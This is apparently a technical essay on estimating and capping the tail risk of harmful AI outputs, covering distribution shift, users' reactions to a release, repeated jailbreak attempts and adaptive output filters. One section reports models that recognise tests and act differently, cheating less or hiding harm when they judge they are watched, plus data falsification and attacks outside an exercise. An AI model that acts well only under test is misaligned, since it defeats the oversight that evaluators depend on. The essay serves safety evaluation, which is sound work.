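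Reweighting cannot supply evidence that the test lacks. Suppose 30,000 test outputs are all harmless, but only 300 of them concern that topic. By the rule of three, the harm rate on the topic could still be 1%. If the topic makes up a tenth of real traffic, harmful outputs on it could be 1 in every 1,000 of all outputs, which would give a CVaR of 1. The weighted estimate would still be zero, because every loss in the test is zero.

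Weighting by topic or language also assumes that people word their requests within each category as the testers did, and the rewording experiment shows how badly that assumption can fail. If the developer can still run the model, drawing new test prompts from the logs is simpler and avoids estimating ratios. Reweighting is more useful when the outputs already exist and grading new ones would be expensive.

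### Requiring the cap to hold for a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation handles an unknown shift by requiring the cap to hold for every distribution in a chosen set of plausible ones, called the ambiguity set. If the set is defined by a limit on the density ratio, this needs no new method, because CVaR is already the largest mean loss that can result from making cases up to 1/(1−α) times as common. Allowing cases to become up to a further c times as common only raises the confidence level, for example from 99.9% to 99.99% when c is 10.

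Most of the recent work uses Wasserstein sets, which contain every distribution within a distance r of the sample. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Pflug and colleagues first studied worst-case risk over such sets in 2012. For a loss that is linear in the allocation x, *Wasserstein robust combinatorial optimization problems* (2023) gives the worst case exactly:

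$$\text{worst-case CVaR}=\text{sample CVaR}+\frac{r\,\lVert x\rVert}{1-\alpha},$$

provided that 1−α is larger than 1/N. Here ‖x‖ measures the size of the allocation. The extra term arises because moving a scenario by some distance changes the loss by at most that distance times ‖x‖, and the worst shift moves only the scenarios in the tail.

The extra term can be expensive for an insurer. In the example with five Gaussian lines, the size of the optimal allocation (the square root of the sum of the squared holdings) is about 25. If the true returns may differ from the model by a distance of only 0.01, the worst-case CVaR at α = 0.99 is about 125, above the cap of 100. Reducing every holding by a fifth would bring it back to the cap, but would also reduce the profit by a fifth.

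The method can still help in practice. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Al Taha and Bitar, 2026) builds forecasts that minimise the worst-case CVaR of the squared error. It uses the type-2 Wasserstein distance, which is based on squared movements, and shows how to compute exactly the best forecasting rule among those that are linear plus a constant. On real wholesale electricity prices, these forecasts had a lower CVaR on new data than those from existing methods. However, electricity prices vary continuously, so this result is weak evidence of protection against an entirely new kind of prompt.

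The developer of a finished AI system has no allocation to adjust and can only require a better test result. In the running example, the sample CVaR plus 1,000r must be at most 0.1, so if r is above 0.0001, every system fails, even one that never causes harm in the test. *Shift-Aware Gaussian-Supremum Validation for Wasserstein-DRO CVaR Portfolios* (2025) describes the same dilemma for investors, where a small radius may fail to protect against the shift and a large one ruins performance. The paper proposes a way to choose the radius from data, but a radius chosen from past data cannot account for an input that has never occurred.

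The kind of ambiguity set matters as well as its size. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) finds that different sets make worst-case CVaR sensitive to different aspects of the losses beyond the VaR, so a decision can be robust by one measure and not by another. Sets that limit the density ratio can only make sampled cases more or less common. Wasserstein sets also allow cases that were not in the sample, but the farther these are from the sampled cases, by the developer's chosen measure of distance, the less probability they can receive.

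More than one distribution often attains the worst-case value, so any one of them is a poor guide to what could go wrong. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) describes a distribution that maximises VaR by raising the milder losses in the tail to a common level. For the system with a test CVaR of 0.05, graded on a continuous scale, a distance of 0.0001 is enough to give the harmless outputs in the tail a loss of about 0.105 each, which raises the CVaR to 0.15. Turning one harmless output in 10,000 into a fully harmful one raises the CVaR by the same amount but would call for a different safeguard.

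### Bounds from a related distribution

*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* sharpens the total variation bound. Suppose that, at every loss level, the share of deployment cases above it exceeds the share of test cases above it by at most ε. If ε is smaller than the tail fraction and no loss exceeds b, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{deploy}}_\alpha\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\alpha}\,b+\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\alpha}\right)\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{test}}_{\alpha+\varepsilon}.$$

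Like Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound, this one moves a share ε of the cases to the worst possible loss. It is tighter than the total variation bound when the cases pushed out of the tail were harmful. For example, suppose α = 0.95, ε = 0.01, every loss in the test tail is 0.4, and the worst possible loss is 1. The total variation bound is then 0.6, and this one is 0.52. In the running example the two bounds are equal because the cases pushed out are harmless.

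The deployment CVaR also has a lower bound, which can justify rejecting a system. If the test harm rate is 3 in 10,000 and the test and deployment loss distributions differ by at most 1 in 10,000, the deployment CVaR is at least 0.2, twice the cap.

The developer still has to know ε. If ε is 1−α or more, the upper bound is just the largest possible loss, so at α = 0.999 the two distributions must agree to within one case in 1,000 for the bound to be useful. The paper suggests using a related distribution that is easier to sample, such as a simulation, and its theorem holds for any ε the developer can justify. Nobody has yet shown agreement to within one case in 1,000 for simulated conversations with an AI system.

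### A budget for the shift

For binary harm, a developer can combine the bounds. Let p be the test harm rate, c the largest density ratio among the kinds of requests that the test covered, and η the share of deployment requests that it did not cover. Even if every uncovered request leads to harm, the deployment harm rate is at most

$$c\,p+\eta.$$

To meet the cap with c = 10, the developer could split it equally between the two terms. The test harm rate must then be at most 1 in 200,000, and supporting that limit takes about 600,000 independent outputs, all harmless. The uncovered share must be at most 1 in 20,000, and supporting that limit takes the 60,000 real requests, all of a covered kind. With 95% confidence in each limit, the developer can have at least 90% confidence that both hold.

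Neither sample supports the choice of c = 10. The developer could defend it with records of how much the mix of requests has changed, but a new group of users or a new feature could push the ratio above any seen before. The 60,000 requests also come from past users, so the developer would have to repeat that check as use changes.

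## When users or the model respond to the test and the cap

Releasing a model can change the requests it receives. If a new version refuses less often, people who want harmful answers have more reason to use it, so its requests become more dangerous than those in the developer's logs. A limit on the density ratio, or on the share of uncovered requests, treats any change in inputs as independent of the release.

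*Performative Prediction* (2020) gave this kind of feedback a general theory by letting the distribution of cases depend on the decision. Write D(θ) for the cases that arise when system θ is in service, and C(φ, θ) for the CVaR of system θ on the cases from D(φ). *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the same two-part quantity for the average loss. If the old system φ was in service when the developer collected the sample, sample average approximation converges to the best θ that satisfies

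$$C(\varphi,\theta)\le K,\qquad\text{but compliance after release requires}\qquad C(\theta,\theta)\le K.$$

However large the sample, the method solves the problem for the distribution before the choice.

Suppose a developer can loosen a model's refusals, which helps ordinary users but lets through a larger share of harmful requests. The current setting lets through 2% of them, and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Based on the logs, the developer could let through 10% and exactly meet the cap of one harmful output in 10,000. But if the number of harmful requests grows in proportion to their chance of success, 1 request in 200 is harmful after the update. The model then produces one harmful output in 2,000, and the CVaR is 0.5, five times the cap.

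If the developer then repeats the calculation with the new logs, it gives 2% again. Harmful requests fall back to 1 in 1,000, the next calculation gives 10%, and every second release breaks the cap. A setting of about 4.5% would meet the cap even after users respond, but the calculation never reaches it. With a weaker response, where harmful requests grow with the square root of their chance of success, the settings go from 10% to 4.5% to 6.7% and settle near 5.8%. *Performative Prediction* proves a similar general result for average losses. Repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the distribution responds weakly enough to the decision, and it can fail to converge if any of these conditions fails.

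A system is called performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. Apart from sampling error, a stable system complies with the cap, because it passes the test on the cases that its own deployment produces. It may not be the best system that complies, though. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that stable solutions can be far from optimal, and that a convex loss doesn't guarantee a convex problem once the distribution responds to the system. The convergence proof for the capped allocation problem requires convexity, so an insurer whose terms attract riskier customers can't rely on that proof.

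The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) compares the situation to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. Sample average approximation treats the users' response as if it had already happened. To do better, the developer has to predict how users will respond to a system they haven't seen.

### Users who try again

The simplest response to a refusal is to ask again. If a prompt has a prompt-level risk of r and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gives a harmful output is

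$$1-(1-r)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a probability r = 1/10,000 of producing a harmful output, a user who makes k = 10,000 attempts has a 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one. Half of users who keep trying will succeed within about 6,900 attempts.

Retrying raises the harm rate per person but not per output. A user who stops at the first success makes 10,000 attempts on average, so the prompt still produces one harmful output in 10,000. Suppose one user in 1,000 makes up to 10,000 attempts and nobody else receives a harmful output. The service meets the per-output cap, but 6.3 users in 10,000 obtain a harmful output, and the CVaR per user at α = 0.999 is 0.63. Keeping the chance of success at 1 in 10,000 for someone who makes 1,000 attempts requires a risk per attempt of about 1 in 10 million, and the zero-failure test for that limit requires 30 million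 outputs.

Persistence can also change which of two models looks safer. In the repeated-sampling experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given harmful answers to more of them.

The formula needs the risk of the particular prompt, and an average over prompts is a poor substitute. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with the wording unchanged. Manual inspection found at least one real success for about 42% of the requests, while an automated judge that only looked for refusal phrases found one for 100%. If all 50 requests carried the same risk, the manual result would imply a risk of about 0.5% per attempt, and 1,000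 attempts would succeed at least once for nearly every request. If instead 21 requests carried a high risk and the other 29 carried none, more attempts would not raise the share above 42%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models such differences with a beta distribution and separates attempts spread over random requests from attempts that all target one request. If the average risk is 1 in 10,000 and the beta distribution's first parameter is 0.1, most requests are nearly safe and a few are not. One attempt at each of 10,000 random requests then has a 63% chance of producing harm at least once, as before, but 10,000 attempts at a single random request have only a 21% chance.

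The spread-out case matters for a service as a whole. Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one harmful output among up to 500,000 queries, and found it can be high even when no individual query is likely to succeed.

Some evaluators now report risk by number of attempts. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Gray Swan uses 1,810 selected attacks to estimate how often instructions hidden in outside material hijack the model. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure reflects a determined attacker's chances better than a per-output rate does, although 15 is a small number of attempts.

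Real users also learn between attempts, dropping wordings that fail and sharing those that work. Suppose a prompt with a 50% risk makes up 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests, so it adds 1 harmful output in 200,000. If people share it until it is 100 times as common, it adds 1 harmful output in 2,000, and the CVaR is 0.5. A developer who had allowed for a density ratio of 10, based on past changes in the mix of topics, would not have allowed for this increase.

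### When the model can tell a test from use

The bounds for a change of inputs also assumed that an unchanged system gives each output with the same probability in testing and in deployment. A model that recognises tests can violate this assumption. Its output probabilities depend on its whole input, including system instructions, formatting and tool responses, so the same user request can lead to different behaviour if something else in the input reveals a test. The test outputs may then be independent draws, but they don't come from the deployment distribution, even if the test requests match real ones.

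Let h be the harm rate in testing, and let s be the share of deployment cases in which the model behaves in a way that never appears in testing. The chance of N harmless test outputs is

$$(1-h)^N,$$

which does not contain s. Every value of s explains a clean test equally well, so a tester who thought there was a 10% chance that s was large should still think so after 30,000 clean outputs, or 30 million. If all of the hidden behaviour is harmful, the deployment harm rate is (1−s)h + s. Even with h = 0, the system meets the cap only if s is at most 1 in 10,000.

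A tester can read a sample of real requests to estimate what share are of kinds the test didn't cover. This method can't estimate s, because the requests may look exactly like the tested ones. The developer has to grade outputs from real use, or show that the model can't tell tests from real use.

A model can defeat a test for rare harm even if it recognizes tests imperfectly. The GPT-5.2 classifier of Williams and colleagues mistook about 5% of real records for tests, but missed only about 1 in 10,000 of the records from tests for scheming. If a model could act on this ability and caused harm whenever it judged a situation to be real, it would cause harm in about 1 in 10,000 of those tests. That rate is at the cap, and the model would pass the plug-in check on 10,000 outputs 74% of the time. In deployment it would cause harm in about 95% of cases. A model that caused harm in only one in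 1,000 of the cases it judged real would pass the zero-failure test 99.7% of the time, but its deployment CVaR would be about 0.95.

These are worst cases because the classifier was given complete records and a direct question, whereas a model performing a task has to detect the cues without being asked, and early enough to act on them.

### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They measured recognition by the chance that a model gives a random evaluation record a higher "test" score than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and within each developer's family the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound on how well models recognise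 tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. They did not measure whether recognition changes behaviour.

The distinction also appears in the models' internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models, and in every model the classifiers separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7 on the same scale.

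Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was in an alignment test. They found such signs in 26.8% of the records from scheming tests and 0.018% of those from real use. In conversations they rebuilt from real traffic, the rate was 0.007%. The classifier's judgements seemed to rest largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions, which evaluators can remove.

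It is harder to make a test that an agent will mistake for real use, because the test has to reproduce the files and services the agent works with. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the responses of an agent's tools. Without extra help for the simulator, a judge mistook the simulated records for the real ones in 11.6% of head-to-head comparisons. The rate rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original record, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the records apart.

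Such a match may not last when the model changes. The rebuilt conversations came from GPT-5.2, so the earlier replies were in its own style. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote a conversation remain even after another model rewrites the last nine messages. In OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra on past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The simulated records won 42.6% of comparisons with real ones. OpenAI considers this win rate more informative because several models had produced the original traffic.

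### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The clearest recent sign that a model may behave differently when told it is being tested comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). peralice put Anthropic's models in an environment with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment and an explicit announcement. Still, if a test contained an equally clear cue that was absent in use, it would measure a cheating rate of 7% for a model whose real rate was 34%.

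Outside evaluators have discounted good results for this reason. Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to the model recognizing that it was being tested, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). OpenAI reports that Apollo later tested GPT-6 Astra, which falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates, which came from a short testing period, were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

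OpenAI's simulation, by contrast, found little effect from test awareness. On 54,218 past coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. This is good evidence that stated awareness did not produce Astra's advantage. It can't rule out unstated awareness, and it concerns the difference between two models, whereas a cap limits the risk of one. If each flag counts as a loss of 1, Astra's rate of 6.3 in 10,000 is six times the limit in the running example.

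Recognizing a test can also make a system look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. An explicit ban on internet access reduced this to 2 of 500. Astra often raised the possibility of a simulation in its reasoning, and the institute does not yet know how much that affected its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the test overstated the danger.

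Anthropic looks for signs of test awareness inside the model as well as in its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much those choices would have differed without that awareness, or in which direction. A developer would need both the size and the direction of the difference to correct a measured harm rate.

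### Tests that wear out

A test also stops being a fresh sample when its prompts leak into the training data or its results guide repairs to the model.

Suppose a test of 30,000 outputs finds six harmful ones, twice the permitted rate, and the developer repairs all six failures. A second run on the same prompts would be clean, but other kinds of failure may remain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next case is of a kind not yet seen as roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. If the six failures were of six different kinds, unseen kinds of failure still occur in about 6 of every 30,000 outputs, and the repairs have hardly reduced the risk. If all six were of one kind, the repair may have removed most of the risk. Six failures are too few for a precise estimate, so the developer needs a new sample in either case.

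OpenAI guarded against this in its tests of resistance to misuse by using an attacker model that played no part in Astra's training to write half of the fixed prompts. It also built several of its alignment tests after training had ended. These precautions work for one release, but only until the results are used to guide the training of the next.

The fixed prompts are also biased because attacker models wrote them to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those older models to do badly on them. A new model with as many weaknesses, but different ones, would look like an improvement.

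### What a new test costs

Each update changes the model's output distribution, so the old test no longer describes the deployed system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Its rate of harmless answers to single requests was also slightly lower.

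Testing an updated system only for new failures doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. The updated system's harm rate is at most the old rate plus the rate of outputs that are harmful now but were not before. If the old rate is half the cap, the developer has to show that the rate of new failures is below 1 in 20,000. That takes about 60,000 clean comparisons on fresh prompts, while testing the updated system from scratch takes 30,000 clean outputs.

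Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). To estimate the cost of testing, suppose each test prompt has 500 tokens and each answer 1,000, and that a grader at the same price reads both and writes 200 tokens.

| Test | Outputs | Answers | Automated grading | Human grading, one minute each |
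|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero failures allowed | 30,000 | $1,300 | $600 | 500 hours |
| 22 failures allowed | 314,000 | $13,800 | $6,300 | 5,200 hours |
| Zero failures, for users who try 1,000 times | 30 million | $1.3 million | $600,000 | 500,000 hours |

For short answers, a developer can easily run the first two tests at every update, as long as an automated grader is accurate enough. Collecting 30,000 independent prompts that neither the model nor its developers have used before will probably be harder. Recent logs are the obvious source, but their prompts come from people using the old version, so they leave out any changes users make in response to the new one.

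Long agent tasks are far more expensive. If the model writes a million tokens per task, the output alone costs $40 per task, so the zero-failure test costs $1.2 million and the test that allows 22 failures costs about $12.6 million, before grading.

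## Adjusting the system during use to hold the cap

A test can only accept or reject a system. A developer whose system fails the test, or whose users change after release, can put an adjustable filter between the model and its users. An automatic grader scores each output for harm, and the filter releases only outputs that score below a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful outputs, but also more harmless ones. Unlike the CVaR terms in training, the filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer only has to choose the threshold.

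### Setting the threshold before release

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, choose the threshold so that the CVaR of harm, as people judge it, stays within a cap. Their method needs a sample of prompts, a grader, and human ratings of the model's responses:

1. For each prompt, generate a set of candidate responses and have people rate the harm of each.
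2. For each possible threshold λ, keep the candidates that the grader scores below λ. Record the worst human rating among them, or zero if none remain, because the system would then refuse to answer.
3. Compute the sample CVaR of these worst ratings over all the prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the largest λ at which the CVaR plus its margin is within the cap, provided that the same is true of every smaller λ.

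With a margin of 1.645 standard errors, the released responses meet the cap with probability at least 95% in the limit of many prompts. This guarantee holds however bad the grader is, because the method uses human ratings to decide which thresholds pass. If the grader's scores were unrelated to harm, the method would lower λ until the system refused enough requests to meet the cap.

A developer can try many thresholds without the correction needed for trying many systems. Raising λ only adds responses, so the worst rating for each prompt can only rise, and the true CVaR crosses the cap at a single point. The method makes a mistake only if the sample passes the threshold at that point, so the developer only has to limit the error of one test.

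Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts, with up to 32 responses to each from Llama 2 7B. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, stood in for the human raters, and versions retrained on biased data served as graders. The rank correlation between Detoxify's scores and the grader's was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the version. They chose the threshold on 6,000 prompts and measured the CVaR on the other 4,000, with α between 0.5 and 0.9 and caps between 0.15 and 0.35. The average CVaR stayed within the cap in every setting. When the grader correlated better with Detoxify, the system had to generate fewer responses before one passed.

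The tail contains 600 of the 6,000 prompts at α = 0.9 but only six at α = 0.999. The running example also has binary harm, whereas the theorem assumes a continuous loss. If no released response in the sample is harmful, the standard error is zero and the margin disappears. A threshold exactly at the cap of one harmful output in 10,000 has a 55% chance of producing such a sample, so about 55% of the time, instead of 5%, the method would choose a threshold that breaks the cap. Chen and colleagues also give two versions with finite-sample guarantees, but neither can give a bound below 0.5 with 6,000 prompts and α = 0.999.

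The exact binomial test works here. With about 30,000 rated prompts, the developer can choose the largest λ at which no released response is harmful and have at most a 5% chance of breaking the cap.

The developer must also limit how often the system tries again after a blocked response. Chen and colleagues suggest sampling until a response passes, but the calibration counts a prompt as a harmless refusal if all its candidates fail. Suppose that for certain prompts the grader passes only one response in 100, and those that pass are harmful. With 32 candidates, the calibration counts 72% of these prompts as refusals. If the deployed system keeps sampling, all of these prompts eventually produce a harmful response, about 3.6 times as many as in the calibration. The two rates match if the system instead refuses after 32 failed attempts.

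### What exchangeability provides

The proof assumes that prompts are drawn independently from one distribution. Related methods need only exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these methods, conformal risk control, among other techniques to calibrate filters.

Suppose a developer has 9,999 rated prompts and sets the threshold λ as high as possible without releasing a harmful response to any of them. The next prompt leads to harm only if it would be the first of the 10,000 to get a harmful response as λ rises. If every ordering of the prompts is equally likely, each has the same chance of being first, so the chance that the next prompt leads to harm is at most 1 in 10,000.

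This takes a third of the prompts that the exact test needs, but the guarantee holds only on average over the samples the developer might have drawn. The threshold from any particular sample can still have a 37% chance of exceeding the cap. Exchangeability also fails if later requests differ systematically from the rated ones, and Chen and colleagues warn that their guarantee may not hold then either.

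### The grader and the cost of safety

Calibration against human ratings prevents a poor grader from making the system look safer than it is, but it can't make the grader better at finding harm. Schirmer and colleagues tested filters that score a response or conversation as it unfolds and raise an alarm when the safety score drops below a threshold set to limit false alarms. The filters caught nearly all the harmful cases in single exchanges, using a classifier trained for that data, but fewer than 80% in red-team conversations, using the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard.

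A filter that misses a fifth of harmful outputs can lower the harm rate only about fivefold, so the system would meet the cap only if the unfiltered model produced at most about 5 harmful outputs in 10,000. A stricter threshold would let the system meet the cap with a more dangerous model, but it would also cause more false alarms.

### Calibrating for a known shift

An earlier method from Zollo and colleagues, which chooses among prompts instead of thresholds, can adjust for a change in the mix of requests, provided any given request carries the same risk before and after. The developer needs rated cases from the old distribution and unrated requests from the new one. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart gives an interval for each request's density ratio, its likelihood under the new distribution divided by that under the old. The developer keeps each rated case with a probability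 proportional to its estimated ratio, so the remaining cases resemble the new distribution. The developer then computes the risk bound from these cases, allowing for errors in the ratios.

Zollo and colleagues applied this adjustment to 40,000 scored ordinary requests and 38,961 unscored red-team requests. Without it, the upper bound on the median toxicity score was 0.00078, which failed because the actual value was slightly higher, at 0.00083. The adjusted bound of 0.01541 was valid, but it was about 19 times the actual value. A median is also far easier to bound than the worst thousandth.

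If some requests become ten times as common, the adjustment leaves only about a tenth of the rated cases, so a developer who needs 30,000 has to start with about 300,000.

### Correcting the threshold after each output

In later work, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, make no assumption about how the data arise. In round i, the filter uses threshold λᵢ. The developer then observes the loss Lᵢ of the released output, between 0 and 1, with a refusal counting as 0. The method also keeps a value cᵢ for the threshold in the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, and updates λ as follows:

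$$\ell_i=c_i+\frac{(L_i-c_i)_+}{1-\alpha},\qquad \lambda_{i+1}=\lambda_i-\gamma(\ell_i-K).$$

The filter becomes stricter when ℓᵢ exceeds the cap and looser when it doesn't, and the step size γ sets how fast it changes. The next c minimises the sum of all past ℓ's plus a penalty for distance from 1/2, and this penalty matters less as rounds accumulate.

For every sequence of losses, even one that an adversary chooses after seeing the threshold, the theorem guarantees that

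$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(L_1,\dots,L_N)\le K+\frac{C}{\sqrt N}.$$

The proof begins by adding up the updates, which makes the intermediate thresholds cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\ell_i-K)=\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_{N+1}}{\gamma}.$$

The average ℓ can therefore be far above the cap only if λ ends far below zero. When λ is below zero, the filter blocks everything, so the losses are zero and c soon falls, which stops λ from falling further. The sample CVaR is the lowest average ℓ that any fixed c can give, and Chen and colleagues prove that the changing values cᵢ cannot give a much lower average.

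The constant C grows rapidly with α. Their theorems give the following values, leaving out a smaller term that matters only at the start.

| α | C | Rounds before the guarantee reaches 0.2, for a cap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15 | about 25,000 |
| 0.99 | 2,600 | about 660 million |
| 0.999 | 251,000 | about 6.3 trillion |

For binary harm there is a much better guarantee. When harm is rarer than the tail fraction, the best c is zero, so the developer can fix it there. In the running example, each harmful output then lowers λ by 999.9γ, and every other round raises it by 0.1γ. Nothing gets through when λ is below zero, so λ can never fall below −999.9γ. Adding up the updates shows that the number of harmful outputs in N rounds is at most

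$$\frac{N}{10{,}000}+1+\frac{\lambda_1}{1{,}000\gamma}.$$

With thresholds between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.05, the last term is at most 0.02, so a million rounds can contain at most 101 harmful outputs. This limit holds however users behave and whether or not the model recognises tests, a guarantee that no sample collected before release can support.

The published rule records a loss of 1 whenever λ rises above its maximum, even if the output was harmless. In the running example with γ = 0.05, this would make the filter refuse about 98% of requests to a perfectly safe model. The rule should instead hold λ at its maximum, which avoids these refusals and preserves the upper limit on harm.

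### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on responses from Llama 3.2-3B, with Detoxify again in place of human raters. They used α between 0.75 and 0.9, a cap of 0.1 and γ = 0.05. In each round they ranked the candidate responses to a prompt by the grader's toxicity score and drew from them at random. In one version every rank was equally likely. In another the draws drifted towards more toxic responses over time, and in a third they also jumped back and forth. At the most extreme setting of the third version, 41% of draws came from the most toxic tenth of responses.

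After the first 100 rounds, which the experimenters discarded, the sample CVaR settled near 0.1 in all three versions, though more slowly and with larger swings when the distribution shifted. For comparison, they calibrated a fixed threshold on the first 1,000 cases. It kept the CVaR well below the cap throughout by blocking more than necessary. So in this experiment, adjusting the threshold made the system more useful but no safer.

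A second experiment gives better evidence that adjustment protects against tail risk. It split money between US shares and Treasury bonds from 1991 to 2025. With a fixed split, tail risk rose sharply in the 2008 financial crisis and again after the pandemic. Adjusting the split kept tail risk close to the cap, with moderate fluctuations.

### What it costs to hold the cap

The filter can meet the cap by refusing to answer. Suppose the grader can't distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones, and 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful. With γ = 0.05, the service answers about 1,000 requests, produces one harmful output, and then refuses about the next 9,800. It meets the cap because refusals count as harmless, but it turns away about 90% of requests, and the answers it still gives are as likely to be harmful as before.

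A smaller step avoids such long shutdowns but reacts more slowly. With γ = 0.0001, bringing λ from 1 to 0 takes about ten harmful outputs in a row. The guarantee is an average over time, so it would permit 100 harmful outputs in a row after a million harmless rounds.

The rule also assumes that the developer learns the true harm of each output before releasing the next. At a minute per output, a service with a million outputs a day would need almost 17,000 hours of human rating daily. If the ratings instead arrive a day late and a faulty update makes 1% of outputs harmful, the service releases 10,000 harmful outputs before λ changes. Each one takes 9,999 harmless rounds to offset, so the filter would then have to refuse almost everything for about 100 days.

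An automated grader could supply ratings at once, but the rule would then cap the grader's scores instead of the harm.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that if the distribution can shift arbitrarily, a filter that receives feedback about harm only from the outputs it releases cannot guarantee at every moment that the risk of those outputs is within a target, unless it releases nothing. The guarantee from Chen and colleagues avoids this limit because it averages over time, counts refusals as harmless and allows an error that shrinks with the number of rounds.

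The paper also moved filters from one dataset to another in 16 combinations. Fixed and adaptive thresholds exceeded the target in 14 of them. A monitor that also received feedback on the outputs it held back, and released only outputs it could certify, never exceeded it. Where the target was achievable, this monitor still answered 65% to 97% of inputs. However, the targets were 10% and 40%, so the results are weak evidence about how it would perform with a limit of one in 10,000.

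Tightening the filter after a disaster can't undo the harm. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most guarantees for systems that learn during use assume mistakes are recoverable. Their paper instead multiplies each round's chance of avoiding catastrophe to get the overall chance. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per round, the chance of getting through 100,000 rounds without a catastrophe is about 0.005%.

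In general, a learning algorithm provably either keeps asking a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is learnable, though, both the rate of questions and the shortfall relative to the mentor can shrink towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds that limiting total irreversible damage requires the total shortfall, not just the average, to approach zero. The filter allows one harmful output per 10,000 rounds, so the total it allows grows without limit, and it is suitable only for harms that society can absorb repeatedly.

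### Checking the cap at any moment

A developer monitoring a system in use will want to check the results often. Repeated checks raise the error rate of an ordinary test, as they did for the tester who extended a failed zero-failure test. Anytime-valid tests keep the error rate below a stated level no matter how often the developer checks or when they stop.

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies this idea to one prompt at a time. The system samples independent responses, and an automatic verifier marks each one as valid or invalid. After n responses, the system compares the share of invalid ones with a limit ε, using the margin

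$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\log_2(2n)/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where δ is the permitted error. If the share plus the margin is at most ε, the system returns a fresh response. If the share minus the margin is above ε, it refuses. It also refuses if it reaches a maximum number of responses without a decision.

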